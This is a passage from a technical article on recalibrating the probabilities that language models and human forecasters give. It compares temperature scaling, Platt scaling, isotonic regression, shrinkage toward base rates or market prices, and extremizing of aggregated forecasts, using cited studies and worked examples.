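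A bigger obstacle is that temperature scaling cannot move a written confidence from above 50% to below it. When a model provides logits for four possible answers, a very high T can bring its top answer down to 25%. A single written percentage covers only two outcomes, right and wrong, so raising T only moves it toward 50%. Shen proves that if a model's written confidences are all above 50% and its accuracy is below 50%, its ECE after temperature scaling must exceed the gap between 50% and the accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283, while Platt scaling gave 0.060.

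Eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and task ran into this barrier. Over all 22, Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15, a higher one in six and the same in one. Where Platt scaling did better, the difference was sometimes more than 0.2; where it did worse, the difference was always less than 0.02. With 200 held-out questions per task, adding an intercept was therefore a low-risk precaution.

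Isotonic regression also works well on written confidence if that confidence is miscalibrated. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for three models on seven datasets. The correction lowered the ECE in 19 of the 21 combinations, in one case from 0.38 to 0.014. In the two exceptions, the ECE was already below 0.015.

### Which method works best on language models?

Recent comparisons differ on which correction works best. *CHAIN* (2026) tests six corrections on language models' forecasts of yes-or-no events, across 24 combinations of model and dataset, and finds that temperature scaling works best on average. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which studies confidence that models express in ordinary language, finds that Platt scaling consistently does better than temperature scaling and isotonic regression. For models that revise computer code, *Fine-grained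 Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that temperature scaling is generally ineffective, and that the ECE with isotonic regression differs from the ECE with Platt scaling by only 0.01 to 0.03.

These results make sense if the systems have different errors. A correction with one number is enough when a system's probabilities are too extreme by a constant factor on the log-odds scale. If the system is also wrong about how often it succeeds, the correction needs an intercept too. A developer can tell whether the intercept is needed by fitting the correction with and without it, then comparing their log loss on cases used in neither fit.

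Temperature scaling can also act earlier, on the individual tokens of an answer. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, using three open models and short factual questions. The same answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. They therefore sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the model's confidence from the groups, for example from the share of the ten answers in each group.

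Lamb and colleagues chose a single temperature, T, by how well the model predicted the tokens of correct answers, then sampled with it. They compared it with fixed temperatures of 1 and 0.5, a small network that picks a temperature for each token, and a form of Platt scaling with two adjustable numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The single fitted T usually did best. When Qwen-2.5-7B answered questions about a supplied passage, the spread of its sampled answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.569 at T = 1 and 0.780 at the fitted T. The token-by-token temperatures reached 0.579. Lamb and colleagues think the more flexible methods fit too much to filler words, which are numerous but unrelated to whether the answer is right.

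AUROC can increase because changing T before sampling changes which answers the model produces, and therefore the size of the groups. Temperature scaling preserves only the order of the token probabilities at each step. Raising the temperature at every step can even make the complete text less varied, as Mattei and Loureiro show with a two-token model.

### When people disagree about the right answer

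The methods described so far treat each past case as true or false. This works for most forecasts, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates. It works less well for questions on which people can disagree, such as whether a skin lesion looks malignant or whether one sentence implies another. Developers usually settle these by majority vote, which hides the disagreement.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used an artificial dataset to show how fitting a correction to majority-vote labels can go wrong. For one group of cases, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. The majority vote always picks the first label, so a model that also picks it appears to be right every time. Temperature scaling gave a T of 0.62, which made the model more confident. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority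 labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the label a randomly chosen annotator would give.

The same thing happens with real annotators. For a network that classifies small photographs, Tao and colleagues obtained a T of 2.03 from majority labels and 3.18 from the full range of human labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared these two ways of fitting T in nine combinations of model and dataset, using a Brier score that compares the model's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label. Fitting to majority labels was worse in all nine, by an average of 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for questions about whether one sentence implies another.

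The language figure is probably too high as a general estimate, because half of it comes from models that were right only about half the time. Without them, the difference was still 0.045 to 0.053. Misleading labels worsened isotonic regression's results at least as much on the language questions, so using a more flexible formula doesn't solve the problem. Dogah's largest model had 340 million parameters, and the results may not apply to much larger ones.

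The remedy takes little labelling. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen annotation per case worked as well as the full range of labels. A developer who plans to fit a correction should therefore keep the individual judgements as well as the verdict.

### Temperature scaling on the two track records

On record A, the T with the lowest log loss is 1.99. Temperature scaling with T rounded to 2 removes more than 99.9% of the calibration error, which lowers the Brier score from 0.1733 to 0.1633. It also lowers the log loss from 0.574, which is worse than the 0.558 of a constant base-rate forecast, to 0.496.

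Record B's 99% claims also fail too often. If the developer therefore applied T = 2 to record B as well, its Brier score would worsen from 0.1186 to 0.1262. Fitting T to record B's own outcomes would give a T of about 1.30. The table compares the corrections on the same 1,000 claims, and lower scores are better.

| Correction to record B | 99% becomes | 90% becomes | 60% becomes | Brier score | Log score |
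|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 90% | 60% | 0.1186 | 0.395 |
| T = 2 | 90.9% | 75.0% | 55.1% | 0.1262 | 0.407 |
| T = 1.30 | 97.2% | 84.4% | 57.7% | 0.1193 | 0.386 |
| Platt scaling (slope 0.67, intercept 0.25) | 96.6% | 85.0% | 62.9% | 0.1191 | 0.384 |
| Isotonic regression | 95.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 0.1180 | 0.379 |

Even the properly fitted T leaves the Brier score slightly worse than before. Record B's 99% claims need a T of 1.56 to come down to 95%, while its 90% and 60% claims need a T of 1. Because the log loss penalizes false claims at 99% so heavily, minimizing it gives a T between these values, which improves the calibration of the 99% claims but worsens that of the 90% claims. Choosing T by the Brier score instead would give about 1.06 and hardly change the score. Platt scaling has the same difficulty because it fits a straight line to the log-odds, which can't lower the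 highest claims and leave the rest unchanged.

In record A, by contrast, the temperatures that correct the three levels are 1.99, 2.00 and 2.02, so a single temperature of about 2 works for all of them. Isotonic regression corrects both records perfectly, but this probably overstates how well it would do on new claims, because its corrected values are just the observed rates of the claims it was fitted on. On record B, the 95% cap achieves the same scores with a single number.

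### Does recalibration add any knowledge?

Critics can object that a fitted correction only relabels the confidence the system already stated. It adds no information about the next claim, so a true claim and a false one that were both stated at 90% get the same corrected number. In Shen's results, Platt scaling cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-0.5B on school science questions from 0.497 to 0.022, but the model was right only a third of the time and its AUROC was 0.522, barely better than guessing. Despite the low calibration error, users would learn that the model is unreliable but get almost no indication of which answers to trust.

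The objection is correct about discrimination. Record A's AUROC is 0.717 both before and after T = 2, and the whole improvement in its Brier score comes from lower calibration error. To improve discrimination, a system needs better evidence or better reasoning. *CHAIN* describes a forecasting method that organises causal evidence before the model answers. It reports a Brier score 0.036 lower and accuracy eight percentage points higher than temperature scaling of the same models' direct forecasts achieved.

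But people act on the probabilities themselves, not only on their order. Suppose that checking a claim costs $1 and acting on a false one costs $20. Checking is worthwhile if the claim has more than a 5% chance of being false. A user who takes record A at face value accepts all 400 of its 99% claims without checking, and the 36 false ones cost $720. The correction lowers the stated confidence in those claims to 91%, so the user checks them all for $400. This saves $320, even though the system is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

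Shen states the general result for a user who accepts every claim above some confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person. A strictly increasing correction leaves the same combinations of workload and error rate available to this user, but changes which threshold produces each one. After the correction, "accept anything above 95%" accepts claims that are more than 95% likely to be correct. The user could achieve the same by studying past errors and moving the threshold by hand, but that is also a form of recalibration.

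Recalibration can also add information when claims come from more than one source. Suppose one model's 95% answers are right 80% of the time and another's 85% answers are right 85% of the time. Without correction, the first looks more trustworthy. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) corrects each model separately, which makes their confidences comparable and lets a developer choose between their answers. Domain offsets can similarly raise the AUROC of the combined record, because they can separate two claims made at 90% confidence in different domains, which a single correction would leave tied.

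A bad fit can do harm by leading users to check claims they would do better to accept. Suppose checking still costs $1 but a false claim costs only $5, so that checking is worthwhile above a 20% chance of error. The user accepts Record B's 300 claims at 90%, and the 30 false ones cost $150. If the developer applies T = 2, the confidence on those claims drops to 75%, and the user spends $300 checking them. The AUROC is the same either way, so a developer who monitors only discrimination would not notice the harm.

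## The case for shrinking toward a base rate

A developer with only a few dozen past outcomes can easily fit the wrong correction. A more cautious option is to choose a modest correction in advance and apply it to every forecast:

p′ = p₀ + w(p − p₀)

Here p₀ is the target, usually the base rate for questions of that kind, and w is the share of the forecast's distance from p₀ that remains after shrinking. With p₀ at 30% and w at 0.8, a forecast of 90% becomes 78% and a forecast of 5% becomes 10%. Setting w to 1 leaves forecasts unchanged, while setting it to 0 makes every forecast equal to p₀.

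Shrinkage uses the same algebra as the mixture formula behind the cap, with w in place of 1 − ε, but the argument for it is that every forecast contains some noise.

### Linear and log-odds shrinkage

A developer can also shrink forecasts on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of p′ = log-odds of p₀ + w × (log-odds of p − log-odds of p₀)

If the target is 50%, its log-odds are zero and the formula is temperature scaling with T = 1/w. With any other target, the formula is Platt scaling with a slope of w and an intercept of (1 − w) times the target's log-odds. The table shows the results for w = 0.5.

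| Stated forecast | Linear, toward 50% | Log-odds, toward 50% | Linear, toward 30% | Log-odds, toward 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74.5% | 90.9% | 64.5% | 86.7% |
| 80% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| 10% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| 1% | 25.5% | 9.1% | 15.5% | 6.2% |

Linear and log-odds shrinkage give nearly the same result for a forecast of 80% but very different results for one of 99%. Linear shrinkage limits how extreme any forecast can be. With a target of 30% and equal weight on the forecast and the target (w = 0.5), every result falls between 15% and 65%. Log-odds shrinkage still allows results near 0% or 100%, so it suits systems whose most confident forecasts contain real information.

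The choice of target matters most when the events are rare. Suppose a system forecasts 10% on 700 questions, of which 10% resolve yes, and 70% on another 300, of which half resolve yes. The overall base rate is 22%, but the forecasts average 28%, already too high. Linear shrinkage toward 50%, with a weight w of 0.8 on the original forecast, raises the average to 32.4%. It improves the 70% forecasts but worsens the 10% ones, and the Brier score stays at about 0.150. The same shrinkage toward 22% lowers the Brier score to 0.142.

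The base rate isn't always the best target, as linear shrinkage of records A and B shows. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Correction (w = 0.8) | Record A, Brier | Record B, Brier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1733 | 0.1186 |
| Toward the record's own base rate | 0.1700 | 0.1187 |
| Toward 50% | 0.1651 | 0.1214 |

A developer who doesn't yet know whether their system resembles record A or record B has good reason to shrink toward the base rate, because doing so helps record A and does almost no damage to record B. Shrinking toward 50% helps record A more but harms record B. Halving the log-odds helps record A more than either target, but also harms record B more. The base-rate target does have a drawback on record A, where claims made at 60% confidence come true only 55% of the time. Shrinking toward that record's base rate of 75.4% raises those claims to 63%, further from their actual accuracy.

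### Why extreme estimates regress

A forecast can be high because the event is likely or because an error pushed it up. Among a system's highest forecasts, upward errors are more common than downward ones, because an upward error makes a forecast more likely to be among the highest. The events therefore tend to happen less often than those forecasts suggest. For the same reason, events with the lowest forecasts tend to happen more often than predicted. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

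Suppose that the true chances of a set of events vary around the base rate with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that the system adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. The variances add up, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²) = 25 points. The best linear correction keeps the share of the variance that comes from real differences:

w = 20² / (20² + 15²) = 0.64

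If the base rate is 30%, a forecast of 90% should become 68.4%. The system's extreme forecasts need correcting even if it doesn't overestimate or underestimate on average.

This argument doesn't apply to every system. If a system's forecasts already account for its noise, shrinking them further will make them too moderate. The noise is also hard to measure. Running the system several times on each question shows how much its answers vary, but not the errors that all the runs share.

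### Evidence from clinical prediction models

Medical statisticians have studied shrinkage for decades because models fitted to small groups of patients tend to give forecasts that are too extreme for new patients. *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest remedy. The analyst fits a model, multiplies every predictor's estimated effect by a single factor S (usually between 0 and 1), and adjusts the intercept so that the average forecast matches the overall rate. The ideal S is the calibration slope that the original model would have on new patients.

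The analyst has to estimate S from the same small dataset that caused the problem. Riley and colleagues estimated it for a model of patients' blood pressure one year later, by refitting the model to 1,000 random resamples of the data. With 262 patients, the average estimate of S was 0.94, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.77 and 1.18. With 50 patients, the average was 0.78, and the 95% range was 0.43 to 1.21. The model needed more shrinkage with the smaller dataset, but the estimates varied too much to show whether the analyst should cut the effects by more than half or increase them by a fifth.

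In simulations, most shrinkage methods also tended to shrink least on the datasets that needed it most. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020) report this in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, which covers 60 situations with 1,000 simulated datasets each. Shrinkage improved the average calibration slope, but the slopes often varied more between datasets than they did without shrinkage.

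One common formula for S shows how this happens:

S = 1 − Q/LR

Q is the number of predictors, and LR measures how much better the model fits the data than a model with no predictors. With ten predictors and an LR of 40, S is 0.75. If chance makes the predictors look stronger than they are, LR might be 60. S then rises to 0.83, so the formula shrinks the effects less even though they are more exaggerated.

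Van Calster and colleagues also give a real example, a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer that researchers developed on 754 patients. On another 312 patients its calibration slope was 1.09, so its forecasts were already slightly too moderate. The formula would have multiplied the model's effects by 0.89 and raised the slope to 1.22. With so few test patients, chance may explain part of the result.

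Pate, Martin and Riley (2026) found in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* that resampling estimates S with less bias than the formula in most situations, but that its estimates still vary widely in small samples. They also modelled kidney injury with ten predictors, using samples from the records of 20,413 intensive-care patients. With samples of 100 patients, the models needed an average S of 0.29, while resampling gave an average of 0.43. With 1,000 patients, the averages were 0.87 and 0.88.

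If the data can't show how much to shrink, an analyst can decide beforehand. *To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) compared penalties set in advance with penalties tuned to the data, using ridge regression, which shrinks a model by penalizing large effects. In one test, on 500 simulated datasets of 100 cases with a single predictor, tuning selected the weakest available penalty in 42% of the datasets and the strongest in 38%. A penalty set in advance, on the assumption that the predictor's effect was not enormous, gave much steadier results. Its median calibration slope was 0.82, against 0.07 for the tuned penalty.

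In larger simulations, Šinkovec and colleagues found that a penalty chosen in advance predicted best when the predictors were strong and all of them mattered. When they added irrelevant predictors, the preset penalty was often too weak, and most methods that tuned it by cross-validation predicted better. The excessive shrinkage that tuning can cause may also be fixable. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* attributes some of it to cross-validation choosing the penalty on training sets smaller than the full dataset, and proposes resampling to make them the same size.

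Recalibrating an AI system is easier than fitting a clinical model, because there are only one or two numbers to estimate instead of dozens. But a short track record still gives an imprecise estimate. If a developer fitted a Platt correction to 50 claims with the same mix as record A, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.22. The true slope is 0.50, so the fitted slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07, which would remove nearly all of the system's confidence, to 0.93, which would remove almost none.

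A developer can combine a preset slope with a fitted one instead of choosing between them. Suppose the developer's initial guess for the slope is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the 50 claims give a fitted slope of 0.50. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives a combined slope of 0.66. If 1,000 claims gave the same fitted slope, its standard error would be about 0.05 and the combined slope would be 0.52. The initial guess protects against a bad early fit, and its influence shrinks as more claims are added.

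### InfoDelphi

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes InfoDelphi, a forecasting system that uses shrinkage with preset values. Three copies of a language model forecast yes-or-no events. All three read the documents most relevant to the question, and each also reads some that the others don't. They exchange arguments and the documents they cite, but not probabilities, and then forecast again. The system averages the final forecasts and shrinks the result toward 30%.

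The method shrinks forecasts above 30% more than those below. Above 30%, w is 0.5, so 80% becomes 55%. Below 30%, w is 0.8, so 10% becomes 14%. Li and colleagues chose these values because the model was overconfident mainly when it leaned toward "yes". *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other models, which were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance and overconfident about events they rated as likely.

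Li and colleagues chose the three values using PolyGym, a collection of 250 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They then applied the same values to 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. The table gives the Brier scores, including those for Platt corrections fitted to the same forecasts.

| Correction | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Preset shrinkage | 0.1575 | 0.2006 |
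| Platt scaling, fitted on the other set | 0.1632 | 0.2069 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the same set | 0.1591 | 0.2033 |
| Constant forecast at the set's base rate | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

FutureX is the fairer comparison because the shrinkage values came from PolyGym. On FutureX, the preset rule beat even a Platt correction fitted to the answers. Li and colleagues explain that Platt scaling uses a straight line, while the preset rule bends at 30% and can treat forecasts above and below that point differently. The rule's success therefore comes partly from its better shape, not only from the caution of choosing values in advance.

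The exact target and weight mattered little. Li and colleagues tried seven settings, with targets from 20% to 40% and various weights, and all improved the Brier score on both sets. On FutureX, the scores ranged from 0.1994 to 0.2058, compared with 0.2212 without shrinkage. This suggests that a rough guess can capture most of the benefit.

Shrinkage also helped nine other forecasting methods that Li and colleagues tested. None of them beat a constant forecast at the base rate on PolyGym or FutureX without it, but with it eight did on PolyGym and six on FutureX. However, shrinkage can't improve how a method ranks the questions by likelihood. One question asked whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" during a television appearance, which she didn't. Agents that all read the same documents settled on 68% because she had used the word in a recent interview. The shrinkage formula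 would turn this into 49%, whereas InfoDelphi's agents reached 25% by exchanging arguments.

The evidence comes mainly from tests on one small model, GPT-5.4 mini. Two others, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did nearly as well in the full system, but those scores don't separate the effect of shrinkage from that of the discussion. Li and colleagues also chose the values after inspecting the PolyGym results, so the improvement there may overstate the benefit. When they instead chose the settings using four-fifths of the questions and tested them on the rest, the Brier score was 0.1558, slightly better than with the fixed values. Overfitting on PolyGym therefore probably doesn't explain the gain, but the same values may not work on a different kind of question.

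### A bias of the model or the mix of questions?

Only 23.2% of the PolyGym questions and 35.5% of the FutureX questions resolved yes. The 30% target lies between these rates, so it suited both sets. Under the InfoDelphi rule, no forecast can exceed 65%, which does little harm when few events happen. The rule would do much more harm on claims that mostly come true, raising record A's Brier score from 0.1733 to 0.2011 and record B's from 0.1186 to 0.1890.

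Li and colleagues argue that the weights correct a bias in the model, and that only the target depends on the questions. To test this, they reweighted the results to imitate question sets with yes rates from 10% to 90%. They kept the two weights fixed and re-estimated the target from 30 questions each time. Shrinkage improved the Brier score at every rate. At a 70% yes rate, it lowered the score from 0.3087 to 0.2629 on PolyGym and from 0.2660 to 0.2313 on FutureX.

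This is good evidence for re-estimating the target, and most developers could collect 30 outcomes. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because a constant forecast of 70% would have scored 0.21, better than either of the shrunk results. Also, when the target is 70% or 90%, most forecasts fall below it, where the milder weight of 0.8 applies. The test therefore provides little evidence about the stronger pull on high forecasts, which is meant to correct the model's bias.

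The Platt corrections help to separate the two explanations. Their slopes and intercepts were 0.562 and −0.508 on PolyGym, and 0.379 and −0.408 on FutureX. Each correction shrinks the forecasts' log-odds toward a target whose log-odds equal the intercept divided by one minus the slope. The targets are 24% for PolyGym and 34% for FutureX, almost exactly the two base rates. Much of what changed between the sets was therefore the mix of questions, although Li and colleagues take the different slopes and intercepts as a sign that Platt scaling transfers poorly. Both slopes are far below 1, which suggests that the model was overconfident on both sets.

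The gain probably has both causes. A more direct test would be to ask the model each question in two forms, such as whether a bill will pass and whether it will fail to pass. If the model leans toward "yes", the two probabilities will tend to add up to more than 100%. If they add up to 100% but the forecasts are still too extreme, the problem is general overconfidence, and only the mix of questions justifies shrinking forecasts more on one side than the other.

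### Shrinking toward a market price

A base rate is the same for every question of a given kind, but when people trade on an event, the market price gives a specific target for that event. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that gamblers who bet only part of what their own forecast justifies are already shrinking that forecast toward the market price.

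The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing the size of a bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible over many bets. If a share pays $1 when an event happens and costs m, and the bettor believes that the event has probability p, which is higher than m, the rule is to stake this fraction of their wealth:

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

Many bettors find this too risky and stake only a fraction λ of that amount, which is called fractional Kelly betting. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the smaller stake is exactly what the full rule would recommend to someone who believed

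p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m

This equals m + λ(p − m), which is linear shrinkage toward the market price m, with weight λ on p.

Suppose a bettor has $1,000, the market price is 40 cents, and an AI system forecasts 70%. The full Kelly stake is (0.70 − 0.40)/0.60, or half the bettor's wealth. Staking $500 leaves them with $1,750 if the event happens and $500 if it doesn't. A half-Kelly bettor stakes $250 and ends up with $1,375 or $750. The $250 stake is also the full Kelly stake for a forecast of 55%, halfway between the system's 70% and the market's 40%.

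If the true chance is 55%, repeated full Kelly bets of this kind would reduce the bettor's wealth by about 0.4% per bet in the long run, even though each bet has a positive expected profit. Half-Kelly bets would increase it by about 4.7% per bet. If the system was right and the true chance is 70%, wealth would grow by about 20% per bet with full Kelly and about 15% with half Kelly. Shrinking the forecast therefore gives up some growth if the forecast was good, but it can keep the bettor from losing the whole advantage if the forecast was overconfident.

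The right λ depends on how much the bettor knows compared with the market. In a simple model from Beygelzimer and colleagues, if the bettor's belief is worth t observations and the market's is worth t′, then λ = t/(t + t′). A forecast worth 10 observations should therefore get a weight of a quarter against a market price worth 30. Bettors easily overestimate how much they know compared with the market. In one online contest on sports results, a plain average of all the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

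A bettor who can't judge their own knowledge can learn λ, the weight they give their own forecasts, from results. They raise it when their forecasts beat the market and lower it when they don't. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a bettor who starts by weighting their own forecasts and the market's equally can lose at most half their wealth with this method. It only works where a market has informed traders, which excludes most questions people put to AI systems.

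## The case for raising confidence instead

InfoDelphi averages the forecasts of three agents and then shrinks the result. Other forecasters also take an average but then push it further from 50%, which is known as extremizing. The usual method multiplies the log-odds by a factor d greater than 1:

log-odds of p′ = d × log-odds of p

This is temperature scaling with T = 1/d. If d is 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%, a forecast of 30% becomes 16%, and a forecast of 50% doesn't change.

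### Why an average can be too timid

Suppose four analysts each start at 50% on whether a company will go bankrupt this year. One studies its accounts, one calls its suppliers, one talks to former staff and one reads its loan agreements. Each finds evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%, so the average is also 70%. But someone who had seen all four pieces of evidence should be much more confident. A forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the pieces are independent, they multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6, which gives a probability of about 97%.

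On the log-odds scale, each piece of evidence adds 0.85. Averaging the four forecasts keeps only one of these four contributions, and multiplying the average by 4 restores the other three. None of the analysts was underconfident, because 70% was the right forecast for someone with one piece of evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best use of the group's information, even if every forecaster uses their own information correctly. The average needs to move away from the base rate.

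Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, add a second cause: probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, and three forecasters judge it with errors of −1.5, 0 and +1.5 on the log-odds scale. They will say 81%, 95% and 98.8%. The errors cancel out in log-odds, but the average of the three percentages is only 92%, because the downward error lowers the forecast by 14 points while the upward error, limited by the 100% ceiling, raises it by less than 4.

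The two causes need different remedies. Taking the median of the three forecasts or averaging their log-odds still gives 95%, so either method avoids the second problem. Neither helps the four bankruptcy analysts, whose median is 70%. Baron and colleagues point out that comparing the mean with the median can therefore help show which cause is responsible.

### How shared evidence weakens the argument

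If all four analysts had read the same newspaper article, they would have one piece of evidence between them, and 70% would be the right answer. Most groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a share s of each analyst's evidence, measured in log-odds, is common to all of them and the rest is private. The right factor for n analysts who agree is then

d = s + n(1 − s)

| Share of evidence in common | Right factor for four analysts | Correct forecast when all four say 70% |
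|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 97% |
| Half | 2.5 | 89% |
| Three-quarters | 1.75 | 81% |
| All | 1 | 70% |

Even separate observations can provide overlapping information. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, describe a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. An expert who sees one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. If two experts each see a different toss and both tosses land heads, the right combined forecast is 75%. Multiplying the odds as in the bankruptcy example would give 80%, which is too high. Both tosses are evidence about the coin's bias, but even someone who knew that bias exactly would be unsure about the next toss.

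The usual formula also pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is right only if the forecasters started at 50%. Suppose the base rate is 10% and independent evidence leads each of four analysts to say 30%. Their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 96%, but extremizing their average from 50% with a factor of 4 would lower it to 3%. The formula for log-odds shrinkage gives 96% if the target p₀ is 10% and the weight w is 4, because a weight above 1 moves forecasts away from the target. In general, p₀ should be the probability the forecasters would have given before they looked for evidence.

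### What the forecasting tournaments found

Most of the evidence on people comes from a competition run between 2011 and 2015 by IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. Five university groups forecast hundreds of geopolitical events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers from around the world, won every year.

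In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) combined more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. Their method averages the log-odds of the forecasts, then extremizes the result, moving it closer to 0 or 1 by an amount that depends on a single adjustable number. It did better than several widely used ways of combining forecasts. They argue that fitting only one number also protects the method against overfitting.

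In a later analysis of the project's data, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) used a statistical model to separate three sources of error: systematic bias, random noise and missing information. For untrained people working alone and forecasting 30 days before the outcome, taking a plain average improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information. Even with crowds of up to 75 people, the average was still pulled toward 50%.

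Averaging on a scale that stretches out the extremes, much as log-odds do, removed most of this pull. But it did not correct the bias of the individual forecasters, whose forecasts in this model were already too close to 50%. The 2022 study therefore also tested a correction with a slope and an intercept. For each question, the correction was fitted to all the others. It reduced bias and made better use of the crowd's information. By itself, it did about as well as more complex methods that also favoured recent forecasts and people with good track records.

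The best amount of extremizing depends on who is forecasting. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of group from the project. It illustrates extremizing with a change from 70% to 90%, which takes a factor of about 2.6. A large crowd of people working independently did best with heavy extremizing. Ordinary forecasters in teams of about 15 needed less, because each team had less information in total and its members shared more of it. Teams of superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants each year, needed none. They gathered a lot of information but discussed it so widely that they all knew much the same things.

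The 2022 study also found that a simple average of superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as any other method. It matched even the corrections fitted to past results, except shortly before the outcome. Extremizing the forecasts of a group like this mostly magnifies their remaining noise.

For an AI system, these results suggest looking at how the agents get their evidence. Agents that search separately are more like the independent crowd. InfoDelphi's agents are more like a team because they read the same documents and exchange arguments, so they have less unshared evidence for extremizing to recover.

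### Underconfident intelligence analysts

An individual's forecasts can also need extremizing if that person is habitually too cautious. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports. According to an article in Policy Options, the analysts were highly accurate, and their small calibration errors were mainly due to underconfidence. Surprisingly, they were even more underconfident on harder forecasts than on easier ones.

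The remedy was to replace each stated probability with one closer to how often such events happened. If an analyst says 75% about events that occur 90% of the time, the corrected forecast would be closer to 90%. The developer of an AI system could make the same correction with Platt scaling, which would give a slope above 1. Unlike the factor for a crowd, this slope doesn't depend on how many people contributed.

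*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that training can cause this kind of error. Intelligence agencies teach analysts to beware of overconfidence but give almost no attention to underconfidence. If an agency gives that warning to analysts who are already too cautious, their reports become less informative. A blanket cap or shrinkage rule could likewise make a cautious AI system less informative.

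### The factor of √3

A factor chosen after seeing the outcomes may fit those outcomes too closely. Neyman and Roughgarden derived one that doesn't require any. They imagine that someone chooses a rule for combining forecasts, and an adversary then distributes information among k experts so that the rule does as badly as possible. The rule averages the forecasts and multiplies the average's distance from the prior by d. The prior is the forecast that someone without any of the experts' evidence would make. Their best guarantee comes from

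d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

As the number of experts grows, this factor approaches √3, or about 1.73. The guarantee is the share of the possible improvement over the prior that the rule achieves in the worst case. A guarantee of 1 would mean the rule does as well as someone who had all the experts' information.

| Number of experts | Factor | Guarantee with a plain average | Guarantee with extremizing |
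|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

If the experts all have the same information, the best factor is 1. If the answer is the sum of k independent signals and each expert sees one, the best factor is k. When we don't know which case applies, the factor has to be a compromise that works tolerably well in both.

The result depends on several assumptions:

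- The person combining the forecasts knows the prior.
- Each expert reports the correct expected value given their own information, so none of them is overconfident.
- Errors count by their square, as in the Brier score.
- The experts' information has diminishing returns, in a precise sense that Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes. Roughly, a new piece of information is worth less the more we already know.

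The last assumption can fail. Suppose two experts each know the result of a separate coin toss, and the question is whether the two results differ. Each expert can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. Extremizing doesn't help here, because the average is also 50%.

The theorem also concerns forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, and its factor multiplies the distance from the prior to the average forecast on the quantity's ordinary scale. Doing this with probabilities can give impossible answers. With a prior of 50% and an average forecast of 90%, a factor of √3 would produce 119%. Applying the factor to log-odds avoids this problem, but the proof doesn't cover log-odds.

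Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested the log-odds version on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. All the methods in the table give more weight to recent forecasts, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized from 50%, theoretical factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
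| Extremized from 50%, factor of 1.55 fitted to these questions | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Extremized from the 36% base rate, theoretical factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

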